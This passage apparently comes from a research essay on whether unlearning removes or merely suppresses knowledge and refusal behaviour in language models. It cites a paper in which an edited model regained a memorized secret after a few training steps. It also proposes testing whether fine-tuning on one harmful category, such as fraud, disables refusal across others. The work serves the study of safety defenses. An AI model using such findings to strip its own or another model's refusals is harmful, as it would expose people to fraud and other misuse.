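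Retraining a model on the material it has forgotten is much less informative, because the training supplies that material, and a model that had never seen it might also learn it within a few steps. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a model edited to suppress a memorized secret produced it again after one to three steps of training on the secret, depending on the edit. The paper concludes from this quick return that the secret was not removed. Better evidence is that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, still detected the memorized material perfectly after the edit.

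For knowledge, then, removal and suppression seem to differ in kind, and the difficulty of restoring the knowledge is an imperfect sign of which has occurred. For the disposition to comply, it is more useful to think in terms of how difficult restoration is. A helpful model already has nearly all the information it needs to comply, so even a model without the disposition might acquire it from a few examples. Removing the disposition completely would therefore give little extra protection.

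The test with held-out facts could be adapted to refusal by fine-tuning a defended model to comply with one category of harmful request, such as fraud, and measuring its compliance with unrelated categories. Rapid recovery across all of them would suggest that the fine-tuning had disabled a shared refusal mechanism. As a control, researchers would need to give the same training to a model that follows harmless instructions but has never complied with a harmful one. If compliance spread just as quickly in that model, the test would measure how readily helpfulness generalizes rather than how much harmful behavior the defense had left in the model.
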